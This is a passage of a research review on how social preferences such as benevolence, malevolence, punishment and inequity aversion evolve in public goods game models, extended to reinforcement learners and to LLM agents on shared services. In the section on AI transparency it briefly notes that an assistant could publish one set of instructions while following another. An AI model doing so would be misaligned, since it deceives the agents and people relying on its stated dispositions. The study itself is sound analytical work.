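For agents that object only to their own unfair treatment, the distribution of k did not differ significantly from the human one (p ≈ 0.2), while the distributions for the other four types clearly did. So these agents punished about as much as people do without needing any concern for others, and Hetzer and Sornette call their preference "selfish".

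The match is impressive given that the authors did not tune the model's parameters, but it is weaker evidence about motives than it looks. Failing to find a difference between two distributions does not show that they are the same. The table also has a simpler possible explanation. An inequity-averse agent changes k whenever the last type would, and in other situations too, and it ends up punishing far more. Since k starts at zero and can't become negative, frequent random changes may tend to raise it. The results might therefore depend on how often each type is dissatisfied as much as on what dissatisfies it.

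Hetzer and Sornette also tested whether contributions depend on punishment. They added a habit seen in the human data: players who change their contribution and then get a better return tend to keep changing it in the same direction. With k fixed at zero, this habit destroyed cooperation within a few thousand rounds, but contributions stayed up when k was 0.2. The shift was abrupt, with a tipping point close to 0.2. Above that point, agents spent less on punishment overall because few gave others a reason to punish.

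In this game, a single punisher with k = 0.2 can exactly cancel the gain from free-riding. Withholding a token saves a player 0.6, and a groupmate with k = 0.2 who did contribute that token spends 0.2 on a fine that costs the free-rider 0.6. With a lower k, it takes more than one punisher to make free-riding unprofitable.

Every population in the 2009 simulations contained only one preference, so the simulations could not show whether different preferences coexist. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (2013), also by Hetzer and Sornette, lets preferences compete. In a population that starts out purely self-regarding, aversion to disadvantageous inequity becomes dominant and remains stable. This supports the second claim more than the first, since the new preference largely displaces the selfish one rather than coexisting with it.

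### Rewarders and punishers in small groups

Agents can also reward good behaviour. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, compares reward with punishment in a game simpler than a public goods game. A first player decides whether to help a second player by giving up some of its own payoff. A rewarder in the second role gives up some of its payoff to reward help, while a punisher does so to punish a refusal. A selfish second player does neither.

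In Herold's model, a preference determines how an agent responds, but only payoffs determine whether the preference spreads. The objection to Wang and Szolnoki's copying rule, that other-regarding agents persist partly because they judge others by their own standard, therefore does not apply to Herold's result.

If everyone plays with everyone, rewarders fail because selfish second players benefit from the help that rewarders attract without ever giving a reward. Punishers do slightly better because they have no one to punish, and so lose nothing, while everyone helps. But if first players occasionally refuse to help by mistake, punishers always earn a little less than selfish players and disappear.

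Herold then divides the population into small random groups that play for a while, dissolve and form again. This is called a haystack model, after the biologist John Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend the summer in separate haystacks and mix at harvest time. The first players learn how many rewarders or punishers their group contains, and help only if there are enough. A rewarder never earns more than the selfish players in its own group. But sometimes its presence makes the group cooperative, and then it earns more than it would have as a selfish player there.

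A small example shows the effect. Suppose each group has three second players, and the first players help if at least two of these are rewarders. Receiving help is worth 3 and giving a reward costs 1. If exactly one of the other two is a rewarder, the third gains 2 by being a rewarder as well. If both others are rewarders, it loses 1, because first players would have helped anyway. When a share x of all second players are rewarders, Herold's formula gives a rewarder this average advantage over a selfish player:

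2 × 2x(1 − x) − x² = x(4 − 5x).

The advantage is positive when x is below 80 per cent and negative above it, so rewarders spread when they are rare and stop spreading at 80 per cent. Selfish players make up the rest.

Now replace rewarders with punishers and keep the numbers. A punisher gains 3 if exactly one of the other two punishes, because its presence then secures help that costs it nothing. It loses 1 if neither of them punishes, because first players refuse and it pays to punish them. Its average advantage is

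3 × 2x(1 − x) − (1 − x)² = (1 − x)(7x − 1).

This is positive only when more than one in seven are punishers, so punishers take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

Rewarders give up some of their own payoff when others help, which happens more often as rewarders spread. Punishers give up payoff when others refuse to help, and fewer players refuse as punishers spread. Herold proves that, for a wide range of parameter values, rewarders survive only alongside selfish players, while punishers either vanish or take over the population.

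If both rewarding and punishing are possible, rewarders can help punishers spread. Suppose rewards and fines influence first players equally, and a few punishers enter the population of 80 per cent rewarders. Most groups are already cooperative, so the punishers rarely have to punish, and by the same calculation they earn 0.92 more than selfish players on average. They go on to displace both other types, leaving a population in which everyone is willing to punish but nobody has to. Herold shows that under a technical condition this happens from any initial mix of all the types, provided that punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff by a small enough amount.

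The outcome is full cooperation without coexistence. This is not always good, because punishers can also enforce help that lowers the helper's payoff by more than it raises the recipient's. Rewarders in Herold's model never do that, but they become rarer as groups grow, other things being equal, because a single rewarder is then less likely to be decisive.

### Conditional cooperators in larger groups

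Group size matters even more when agents base their contributions on what they expect from others. In Boyd and colleagues' model, each agent has a fixed strategy. Janssen and colleagues kept the conflicts between groups but let each agent decide based on how many groupmates it expects to contribute. Each agent updates this expectation, which the authors call trust, every generation according to what it sees.

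An agent also gives some weight to the others' average payoff. This weight is similar to the other-regarding weight u, but it can be negative and can differ depending on whether the agent is ahead or behind. An agent with negative weights is competitive and prefers others to earn less. Agents choose the action with the best expected result under these weights, but they copy the weights of agents who earn more, so here too preferences spread according to the payoffs they bring.

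Janssen and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each group size from 2 to 128. In small groups, cooperation was higher than with fixed strategies. The result for pairs is unremarkable because a contributor gives up 0.2 and gets back 0.25, so even a selfish agent gains by contributing. In groups of four, the contributor gets back only 0.125, so contributing helps the group at the contributor's expense.

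Cooperation then dropped sharply as groups grew, at 16 members without punishment and at 32 with it. With fixed strategies, it declined more gradually. A free-rider among conditional cooperators adds nothing to the pot and lowers the others' trust. Some of them then stop contributing, which lowers trust further, although nobody's preferences have changed. In large groups that have lost trust, only agents with a very strong concern for others still contribute. Reciprocity alone therefore protects cooperation poorly in large groups.

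Punishment raised contributions without making agents more caring. In groups of four and eight, agents that gave others' payoffs a high weight evolved when there was no punishment. In models with punishment, such agents spread at first, but competitive agents then replaced them. Many other types persisted alongside the competitive agents.

In this model, a punisher lowers the others' average payoff by four times what it pays. An agent that puts weight w on the others' average payoff and 1 − w on its own gains from punishing only if 4w + (1 − w) is negative, or w < −1/3. No agent with a positive concern for others therefore punishes, and high contributions in such a pool would be weak evidence that its members care about each other.

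By the same calculation, a competitive agent would gain just as much from fining a contributor, but Janssen and colleagues let agents fine only free-riders. The other models make similar assumptions. Hetzer and Sornette ignore fines on people who contributed more than the punisher. Herold leaves out players who punish others for helping, arguing that such a preference could not survive in randomly formed groups. Players in Athens and Muscat did punish contributors, which suggests that these models leave out something important. The omission matters most for Janssen and colleagues, whose model produces agents that would want to punish contributors.

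### Do people care about others, or are they learning the game?

The models are meant to explain why people have the preferences they seem to show in the laboratory. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, doubt that contributions are evidence of any such preferences. They argue that many players contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, and contribute less as they learn from their own payoffs that contributing loses them money. The rival account is that most players are conditional cooperators who stop cooperating when they meet free-riders.

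Both accounts predict a decline, but they differ on what should determine its speed. If people learn from their payoffs, they should learn faster when their own choice has a visible effect on what they earn. Burton-Chellew and West measure this influence as the share of the possible range of payoffs that a player controls. If a contributed token returns a to each of N players, and a is below 1, then

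influence = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + a(N − 1)).

In Fehr and Gächter's game, this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. In larger groups, or with a higher return, groupmates' contributions cause most of the variation in a player's earnings and make the cost of the player's own contribution hard to detect.

To check that this affects learning, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people play without knowing that others were involved, so they could not have been contributing out of concern for the group. The players put coins into a "black box" and saw what came out. With an influence of 43 per cent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent of the endowment over 16 rounds. With an influence of 11 or 12 per cent, they ended at just over half.

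Burton-Chellew and West then collected 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster where players had more influence, as the learning account predicts. Inequity aversion in its usual form predicts that the rate of decline depends on who is in the group, not on group size or the return. The learning account fitted the data better than all the alternatives they tried, including several versions of inequity aversion.

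They also looked at ten games in which players gained by contributing. Both a player who cared about others and a selfish player who understood the game would have had every reason to contribute everything, but people began by contributing 66 per cent of what they could.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin add more direct evidence of confusion. Before their main experiment, they had people play one round with computers that chose at random, and 82 per cent contributed, although this benefited nobody. In the main experiment, contributions fell by 3.6 points per round when players saw only their own payoffs and by 1.9 when they saw only their groupmates' decisions. Afterwards, 54 per cent said they had mainly wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28 per cent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

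Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion by letting people play only after they had correctly answered questions about the game. By their own measure, at most 4 per cent still misunderstood it, yet people kept contributing. They conclude that social preferences play a crucial role, and suggest that people who contribute to computers may be following a social norm.

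In reply, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) note in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of participants in one of the two experiments still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that there was no comparison group with fewer questions, so nobody can tell whether the questions reduced confusion. In the full title of their response, *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues advise experimenters to minimise confusion "rather than" use it to explain cooperation. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain why 74 per cent of participants answered incorrectly.

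Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, compared participants who were told which strategies earn most for the individual and for the group with participants who were not, and found no significant difference in contributions. This is harder for the learning account to explain. If people contribute because they don't know that it costs them money, telling them should have made a difference.

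An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, gave players limited information about the game and found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators. However, the conditional-cooperation account is also incomplete because, according to Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, falling expectations about others are not enough to explain why contributions decline.

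People probably differ more than either account allows. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, re-analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped players by the pattern of their contributions over time, then estimated when each player was inclined to cooperate or defect. They found steady free-riders, steady contributors, and players who contributed almost everything and then abruptly stopped.

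About 21 per cent of the players were "Switchers", who went back and forth with little regard to what their groupmates did. A conditional cooperator would have followed the groupmates, and someone who had learned that contributing loses money would have stopped contributing. Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, so they may be people who have not yet made up their minds. But the shorter and longer games came from different studies, and the categories of player overlap considerably. In the ten-round games, 27 per cent of players resembled another category more than their own. Hausladen and colleagues regard the role of social preferences as unresolved.

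The dispute concerns contributions much more than punishment. Burton-Chellew and West excluded games with punishment from their 237, and learning from payoffs could easily explain why contributions stay up in such games, since free-riders soon learn that punishment lowers their payoffs. This explanation fits the finding in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, because disapproval doesn't lower a free-rider's payoff. It fits less well with *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, in which Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) kept contributions high over many rounds using only a message that appealed to players' goodwill.

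Learning from payoffs does not explain why anyone pays to punish a stranger, because a player who cared only about money would learn from experience to stop. The preference Hetzer and Sornette identify, a dislike of being treated unfairly oneself, could explain the punishment even if most contributions came from players still learning how the payoffs worked.

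## Which preferences survive when players choose their best response

In Herold's model, an agent acts on its preferences, and its payoff then determines whether those preferences spread. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose whatever is best by their own preferences until none can do better by changing its own choice alone. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the approach's influence to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari, who proposed treating preferences as a product of evolution instead of taking them as given.

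Unlike in Wang and Szolnoki's model, a caring agent's preference can spread here only if the agent earns more than a selfish one. It can earn more, even though only the selfish agent tries to maximise its payoff, because co-players who know what an agent cares about can predict what it will do and adjust. In Güth and Yaari's example, two players know each other's preferences, and reciprocity is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with other preferences cannot spread. Guth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found that agents with an incentive to answer harm with harm can also be more successful, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

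In the standard public goods game, a weight on others' payoffs brings no such advantage, because each unit contributed always lowers the contributor's own payoff by the same net amount, and agents with such weights have no reason to respond to one another. The weight can be an advantage only where one agent's effort changes how much the others gain from their own effort.

### A game in which efforts interact

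Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, study such a case. Groups of G players form at random from a very large population. Each player chooses an effort e, and the efforts combine into an output Q that everyone in the group enjoys:

Q = (average of e^(1 − σ) over the group)^(1/(1 − σ))

payoff = Q^α − e^β / β

The parameter σ measures how much the group needs effort from every member. At σ = 0, output is the average effort, so one player can fully make up for another. As σ grows, output depends more on whoever does least. If three players put in 1 and the fourth puts in 0.1, output is 0.74 at σ = 0.2 but 0.51 at σ = 1.2. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, makes each further unit of output worth less than the last. When β is above 1, each further unit of effort subtracts more from a player's payoff than the last.

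A player maximises its own payoff plus λ times the sum of its co-players' payoffs. A positive λ is benevolence, a negative λ is malevolence, and λ = 0 is selfishness. The other-regarding weight u applies to the co-players' average payoff, so the two measures convert as follows:

λ = u / ((1 − u)(G − 1))

In a group of four, u = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3. A malevolent agent has a negative u, which Wang and Szolnoki's model does not allow.

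For any mix of preferences, Cheikbossian and Peña show that the game has one equilibrium in which everyone makes some effort, leaving aside the extreme cases of perfectly replaceable or perfectly complementary effort. Players with a higher λ work harder. How the others respond depends on α + σ:

- If α + σ is above 1, a player's best effort rises when output rises. Efforts are strategic complements.
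- If α + σ is below 1, a player's best effort falls when output rises. Efforts are strategic substitutes.

### How a benevolent agent can earn more

When α = 0.5, β = 2, G = 4 and σ = 1.2, efforts are complements, and each member of an all-selfish group puts in 0.25 and earns 0.4688. If a benevolent agent with λ = 0.1 replaces one member, it puts in about 0.286, and the three selfish members respond by raising their effort to 0.253. The benevolent agent then earns 0.4702, slightly more than a selfish agent earns among selfish agents. With the same effort, it would have earned 0.4675 if the other three had stayed at 0.25, so it gains only because they respond.

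Cheikbossian and Peña define the newcomer's invasion fitness as what a rare newcomer earns among residents minus what residents earn among themselves, which here is the difference between 0.4702 and 0.4688. If it is positive, the newcomer's preference spreads.

The benevolent agent earns 0.4702, while its selfish groupmates earn 0.4788. Everyone in a group enjoys the same output, so whoever works hardest always earns least. Benevolence spreads in this model because most selfish agents are in other groups, where nobody is benevolent and everyone earns 0.4688. In a pool where all agents draw on one service, the natural comparison is with groupmates, who earn more than the benevolent agent. The same problem arose with copying inside a single group.

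When efforts are substitutes, malevolent agents have the advantage. At σ = 0.2, an agent with λ = −0.05 among three selfish agents cuts its effort to 0.220. The selfish agents make up for part of the reduction, so the malevolent agent saves more on effort than it loses in output, and it earns 0.4694.

### Where preferences settle

If newcomers differ only slightly from residents, and every newcomer that can spread replaces the residents, λ moves step by step until small changes in either direction no longer pay. Cheikbossian and Peña show that this happens at exactly one value:

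λ* = (α + σ − 1) / (G(β − α) + α + σ − 1)

With α = 0.5, β = 2 and G = 4, the two values of σ give:

| | σ = 0.2 (substitutes) | σ = 1.2 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | −0.3 / 5.7 | 0.7 / 6.7 |
| λ* | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Equivalent u | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Effort of each player | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Payoff of each player | 0.447 | 0.503 |

Selfish players would put in an effort of 0.25 and earn 0.469 in both cases. The best effort for the group is 0.63, which would earn each player 0.595. Evolved benevolence therefore closes about a quarter of the payoff gap between selfish effort and the group's best effort, while evolved malevolence leaves everyone worse off than selfishness would. The second of the three claims, that cooperation is higher than among selfish agents alone, holds for complements but not for substitutes.

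Cheikbossian and Peña conclude that preferences move towards selfishness as groups grow, and λ* does shrink, to about 0.01 in a group of 40 with σ = 1.2. But λ is the weight on each co-player, and there are now 39 of them. Converted to u, the weight on the rest of the group as a whole rises from 0.24 to 0.31. This adds little to the public good because the incentive to free-ride grows much faster. Selfish agents in this group would put in 0.054 and the evolved agents put in 0.069, while the best effort for the group is still 0.63.

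### When one population splits into several types

Evolution can lead a population to a preference that does not last. Biologists call a trait convergence stable if small steps lead towards it, and evolutionarily stable if newcomers with a slightly different trait cannot invade once everyone has it. In this game λ* is always convergence stable. If it is also evolutionarily stable, the whole population keeps that preference. Otherwise agents with slightly more and slightly less concern for others both do better than the residents, and the population splits. This split, called evolutionary branching, could produce coexistence even if the population started with only one type.

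Branching requires that one player's effort can easily replace another's and that the cost per unit of effort hardly rises as effort increases. Small differences in preference then lead to large differences in effort. Take pairs of players with α = 0.5, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, for which λ* is about −0.67. An agent with λ = −0.63 works 2.6 times as hard as a resident partner at −0.67, but still earns about 0.7 per cent more than a resident paired with another resident, because the extra output is worth the effort. An agent at −0.70 leaves most of the work to its resident partner and earns about 0.4 per cent more than a resident paired with another resident. In the limiting case where efforts are perfect substitutes and each unit costs the same, the agents with the highest λ do all the work and everyone else free-rides.

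Cheikbossian and Peña simulated 5,000 agents over 20,000 generations and saw this split at σ = 0.1 when agents played in pairs. The population stayed uniformly malevolent at σ = 0.3 and uniformly benevolent at σ = 0.7. Branching is less likely in larger groups. At σ = 0.16, populations playing in pairs split, but those playing in groups of four did not. The two cases in the table do not branch because, with α = 0.5 and groups of four, branching requires β below about 1.17.

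Branching occurs only where efforts are substitutes, and there an agent with a positive λ always earns less than a selfish agent would in its place. It works harder than is good for its own payoff, and its co-players respond by working less. This holds whatever preferences the co-players have, so the types that survive branching should range from selfish to malevolent. Output rises with every member's λ, so such a population also produces less than a selfish one. Several types persist, as the first claim requires, but none has a positive λ, so the second claim fails.

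Something similar happens in the hawk-dove game, where each of two players can fight for a prize or yield. Alger and Weibull describe a result by Banerjee and Weibull (1995) in which selfish agents coexist with agents committed to fighting, because a selfish agent that recognises a fighter yields to it. With the payoffs in their example, ten agents in thirteen are fighters.

None of these models was built for AI agents, but they suggest which preferences might spread among them. If agents do interchangeable work, such as clearing a common queue of bug reports, an agent known to pick up whatever the others leave gives them reason to leave more. Selection should then favour agents that care little about the others, or even prefer to see them burdened. If each agent instead supplies a part that the others need, such as one component of a program that runs only when all components work, an agent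 known to work hard makes effort more worthwhile for the others, and moderate benevolence could spread. Holding back requests on a shared service looks more like the first case, since capacity freed by one assistant is as good as capacity freed by another.

### If nobody can see what others care about

All these results assume that players know one another's preferences. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) notes that such models sometimes leave this assumption implicit. Without it, the benevolent agent in the example above would work harder, but its co-players would take it for another selfish agent and stay at 0.25.

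In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that when preferences are hidden, selfish preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, and globally stable in many, provided that the population divides into a large number of groups. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a similar conclusion for two-player games with finitely many actions. According to Alger and Weibull's survey, they showed that when preferences are hidden and matching is random, a stable population must behave as selfish players would in equilibrium.

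Dekel and colleagues found almost the reverse when players can see each other's preferences. In that case, only outcomes that give both players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike can be stable. Suppose mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2. A newcomer that prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner can defect against selfish residents, earning 1 as they do, and cooperate with its own kind for 2. It never does worse than the residents and sometimes does better. This preference succeeds because players who hold it can recognise each other and cooperate only among themselves.

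Real agents will usually have partial knowledge of each other. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often players receive it. An occasional look at another agent's full instructions could therefore matter more than frequent vague hints.

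### Meeting one's own kind

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, accept that preferences may be hidden but question the other assumption, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. People tend to interact with relatives and neighbours and to pick up their values from them, so a rare type may meet its own kind much more often than its share of the population would suggest. Alger and Weibull measure this with the index of assortativity, which is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a rare newcomer meets a resident. The index is 0 under random matching and 1/2 between siblings who inherit their type from a parent.

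The preference that survives in their model has this form:

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same as oneself

They call an agent with this preference *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. Evolution favours the κ that equals the index of assortativity. Residents with that κ already behave in the way that would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff, so a newcomer that behaves differently gets a lower one. *Homo moralis* considers what its own payoff would be if others acted as it does. It does not care about others in the sense used so far, because only its own payoff appears in the formula.

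Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extend the result to groups of any size and state that selfishness is unstable "as soon as there is any assortativity". In the standard public goods game, a little assortativity is not enough. With five players and a productivity of 3, an agent loses 0.4 by contributing and gains 0.6 from each co-player who contributes. *Homo moralis* gives weight κ to what it would gain if all four co-players did the same as it does, so it contributes if 4 × 0.6 × κ exceeds 0.4, which requires κ above one sixth. Below that, it free-rides just as a selfish agent does, and selection favours neither. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma in the 2013 paper, morality makes no difference until κ exceeds one quarter.

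Non-random matching could easily arise among AI agents. If a company gives all its staff the same assistant and those assistants mostly meet on the company's own server, assistants with a new disposition will often meet each other even while that disposition is rare elsewhere. On a service open to everyone, each assistant meets roughly the same mix, so the effect disappears. Agents may also be able to choose whom they work with, and their preferences would then influence the matching. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) treats the indirect approach as incomplete without partner choice.

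### Can AI agents see one another's dispositions?

In principle, software can be far more transparent than people. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines games in which language models submit programs and each program receives its opponent's code before play begins. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, does the same with strategies written in plain English. One player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and works out which choice that player's strategy implies.

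Glass ran a tournament among nine strategies. The winner shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. Transparency thus rewarded conditional cooperation but did little for unconditional generosity, partly because one strategy in the pool punished any strategy that was generous to exploiters. Deception was impossible in the tournament because the text that others read was the strategy itself, whereas an assistant on a shared service could publish one set of instructions and follow another.

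An agent that cannot see another agent's code or instructions may still learn something from knowing which model it faces. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models fell into egoistic and altruistic types, and that this division was stable across all the prompts tested. The agent could also watch what others do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) builds on the idea that enough past actions reveal which strategy best explains an agent's behaviour.

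However, a strategy is easier to infer than a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that actions in strategic settings also depend on what an agent believes about others and how far ahead it plans. For example, a selfish agent and a conditional cooperator that expects free-riding will both contribute nothing.

Visibility also doesn't help if co-players don't respond to what they see. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and language-model agents chose how much risk to take, first alone and then with a partner. The agents took their partner's preferences into account, but less consistently than people did and without the back-and-forth adjustment that people showed. In Cheikbossian and Peña's model, benevolence is advantageous because of that adjustment.

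Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models play differently depending on who they think their co-player is. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played a two-player public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 points to divide each round and a productivity of 1.6. Some players were told only that they faced another AI agent, while others were falsely told that they faced themselves. When both models were instructed to maximise their own payoff, believing that they faced themselves raised contributions by about 3 points per round. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, the same belief lowered contributions by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

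The first result is roughly what *homo moralis* would do if it met a copy of itself, but the second is the opposite. Neither was robust. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules every round and asking for reasoning, the increase among selfish players shrank to about 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may behave more consistently. But agents whose response to a co-player's identity depends this much on the prompt are not choosing a best response in the sense the theory requires.

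DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticise indirect evolutionary models for requiring agents to play an equilibrium under their own preferences. A program can follow any rule its author writes, including one that no preference over payoffs would produce. For example, an agent could work less whenever it detects a co-player that exploits diligent agents. Malevolence would then lose the advantage it has when efforts are substitutes.

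## What changes when agents learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learners don't copy one another, and each keeps the preference its designer built into its reward. This changes both the productivity at which agents contribute and which kinds of agent can share a pool.

### Thresholds for learners and copiers

Suppose that contributing costs 1 and that an agent's choice has no effect on what the others do later. A self-regarding learner's reward changes by r/G − 1 when it contributes, so it learns to contribute only if r exceeds G. For a learner with other-regarding weight u, the change is

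(1 − u)(r/G − 1) + u × r/G = r/G − (1 − u),

so it learns to contribute if r exceeds (1 − u)G.

A longer time horizon makes no difference. The agent faces the same future whichever action it takes, so the value of that future cancels out when it compares the two actions.

When agents copy one another in Wang and Szolnoki's well-mixed population, other-regarding contributors spread among selfish free-riders once r exceeds (1 − u/2)G, halfway between the two learning thresholds. Copying spreads whichever type would lose more, by its own standard, if it switched, and the two losses are equal at the midpoint.

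For groups of five, the thresholds are:

| Weight u | Selfish learner contributes above | Other-regarding learner contributes above | Other-regarding contributors spread by copying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Learning preserves some cooperation at lower productivities but leaves it incomplete at higher ones. When u = 0.5 and productivity is 3, copying would eliminate the other-regarding contributors, but learners with the same weight contribute. At the same u and a productivity of 4, copying would turn almost everyone into an other-regarding contributor, but selfish learners continue to free-ride.

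It also rules out Wang and Szolnoki's cycle of three types, which requires selfish agents who contribute. When r is below G, selfish learners stop contributing, and other-regarding learners cannot turn selfish. The other-regarding agents contribute and the selfish ones free-ride, and the people who set the rewards decide the proportion of each.

The setup therefore guarantees that both types persist. Cooperation is higher than among selfish agents alone, by an amount that depends on the mix of types. If a share x of the agents contribute, the average payoff is x(r − 1), compared with zero when everyone is selfish.

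### A group with three contributors and two free-riders

Suppose three learners with u = 0.5 play with two selfish learners at r = 3. The three contributions become 9, and each player receives 1.8. The contributors net 0.8 and the free-riders keep 1.8.

If a contributor stopped contributing, its own payoff would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, but the average payoff of its co-players would fall from 1.3 to 0.7. Its reward would fall from 1.05 to 0.95, so it keeps contributing. If a free-rider started contributing, its reward would fall from 1.8 to 1.4, so it keeps free-riding. Unlike contributors in a group of copiers, these learners don't compare themselves with players who earn 1 more. Even if the other four players were all selfish, a learner with u = 0.5 would contribute and lose 0.4 every round until somebody changed its reward function.

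This stability depends on the form of the preference. The inequity-averse agent in the earlier example stops contributing if even one of its four co-players free-rides. Three learners with that preference would therefore learn to free-ride here, and the group would end up with nothing.

The learner with u = 0.5 also has to detect a reward difference of only 0.1 between its two actions, while a single co-player that stops contributing lowers its reward by almost 0.5. A real learning algorithm might need many rounds to find the better action, or might settle on the worse one.

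### Q-learning on a grid

The derivation assumes that an agent's choice has no later consequences. But neighbours on a grid can react to one another, and an agent that observes its surroundings may learn to account for their reactions.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 selfish agents on a grid. Each agent starts a game with its four nearest neighbours and learns only from its payoff in that game. Before it acts, it sees whether contributors among those neighbours outnumber the free-riders, equal them or fall short of them. With two actions and three situations, it has six estimates to learn. It normally takes the action with the higher estimate, but in one round out of a hundred it picks at random. Afterwards it updates the estimate for the action it took:

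new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff + 0.9 × best estimate in the new situation).

The 0.1 is the learning rate, and the second 0.9 is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values future rewards.

Among Q-learners, contributors survived above a productivity of about 3.29. When agents instead copied each other by the Fermi rule, the threshold was about 4.59. Just above this threshold, contributors formed clusters, which protected them from free-riders. Contributing Q-learners were scattered evenly across the grid.

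Zheng and colleagues explain the scattered contributors by what happens when free-riding is common. Most agents then have fewer contributors than free-riders around them, which means that either none or one of their four neighbours contributes. At r = 3.32, an agent with no contributing neighbours loses 0.34 by contributing. With one contributing neighbour, it gains 0.33 by contributing and 0.66 by free-riding. Free-riding earns more immediately, but it tends to return the neighbourhood to a state where nobody contributes or earns anything. An agent that learns slowly and values the future takes this into account, so it sometimes prefers to contribute. With a high learning rate or a low discount factor, contributors disappeared.

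The agents did better still when they could stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. The threshold fell to about 2.02, and free-riders never made up much more than a fifth of the population. The simple derivation comes close to predicting this threshold. Agents that stay out take no share of the pot, so the groups shrink. When only two agents take part, a contributor gets r/2 back from its own contribution. Once r exceeds 2, that is more than it contributed, so the group no longer faces a dilemma. Between productivities of 2.13 and 2.50, however, raising productivity reduced contributions, because agents switched back and forth between free-riding and staying out, which made the future less predictable for their neighbours.

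### Other learners in the same game

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, compared copying and Q-learning with a deep reinforcement learning method, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). In MAPPO, a neural network gives each agent a probability of contributing, and training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. During training, a second network, the critic, uses the whole grid to estimate the expected outcome. Each agent acts only on its own last action, the number of contributors in its group and the share of contributors on the grid.

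Each agent on the 200 by 200 grid belongs to five overlapping groups, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all five. Yang and colleagues started with free-riders on one half of the grid and contributors on the other.

| How agents change | Contributors at r = 4.4 | Contributors at other productivities |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | About 76% | Some from 3.7, everyone from 5.1 |
| Q-learning | Slightly under half | Some even at low r, never above 60% |
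| MAPPO | None | None below 5, everyone above 5 |
| MAPPO with a local cooperation reward | Everyone | None below 4.4 |

MAPPO behaves as the derivation predicts for selfish learners in groups of five. At a productivity of 5, where both actions earn the same reward, an average of 42.5 per cent of agents contributed. The switch to contributing came at the same productivity in a version without the shared critic, though its results varied more between runs. So a critic that sees everyone's actions makes learning steadier but gives selfish agents no reason to contribute.

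The local cooperation reward adds 0.75 to an agent's reward for every contributor in its own group, including itself. The agent therefore earns an extra 0.75 by contributing, whatever the others do. An agent that contributes to five groups gives up 5 and gets back r, so with the extra 0.75 it gains by contributing when r is above 4.25. In the experiments, agents switched to contributing at an r between 4.3 and 4.4. The bonus for an agent's own contribution thus accounts for almost all of the effect, and the result is only weak evidence of what agents would do if they cared about their neighbours' payoffs.

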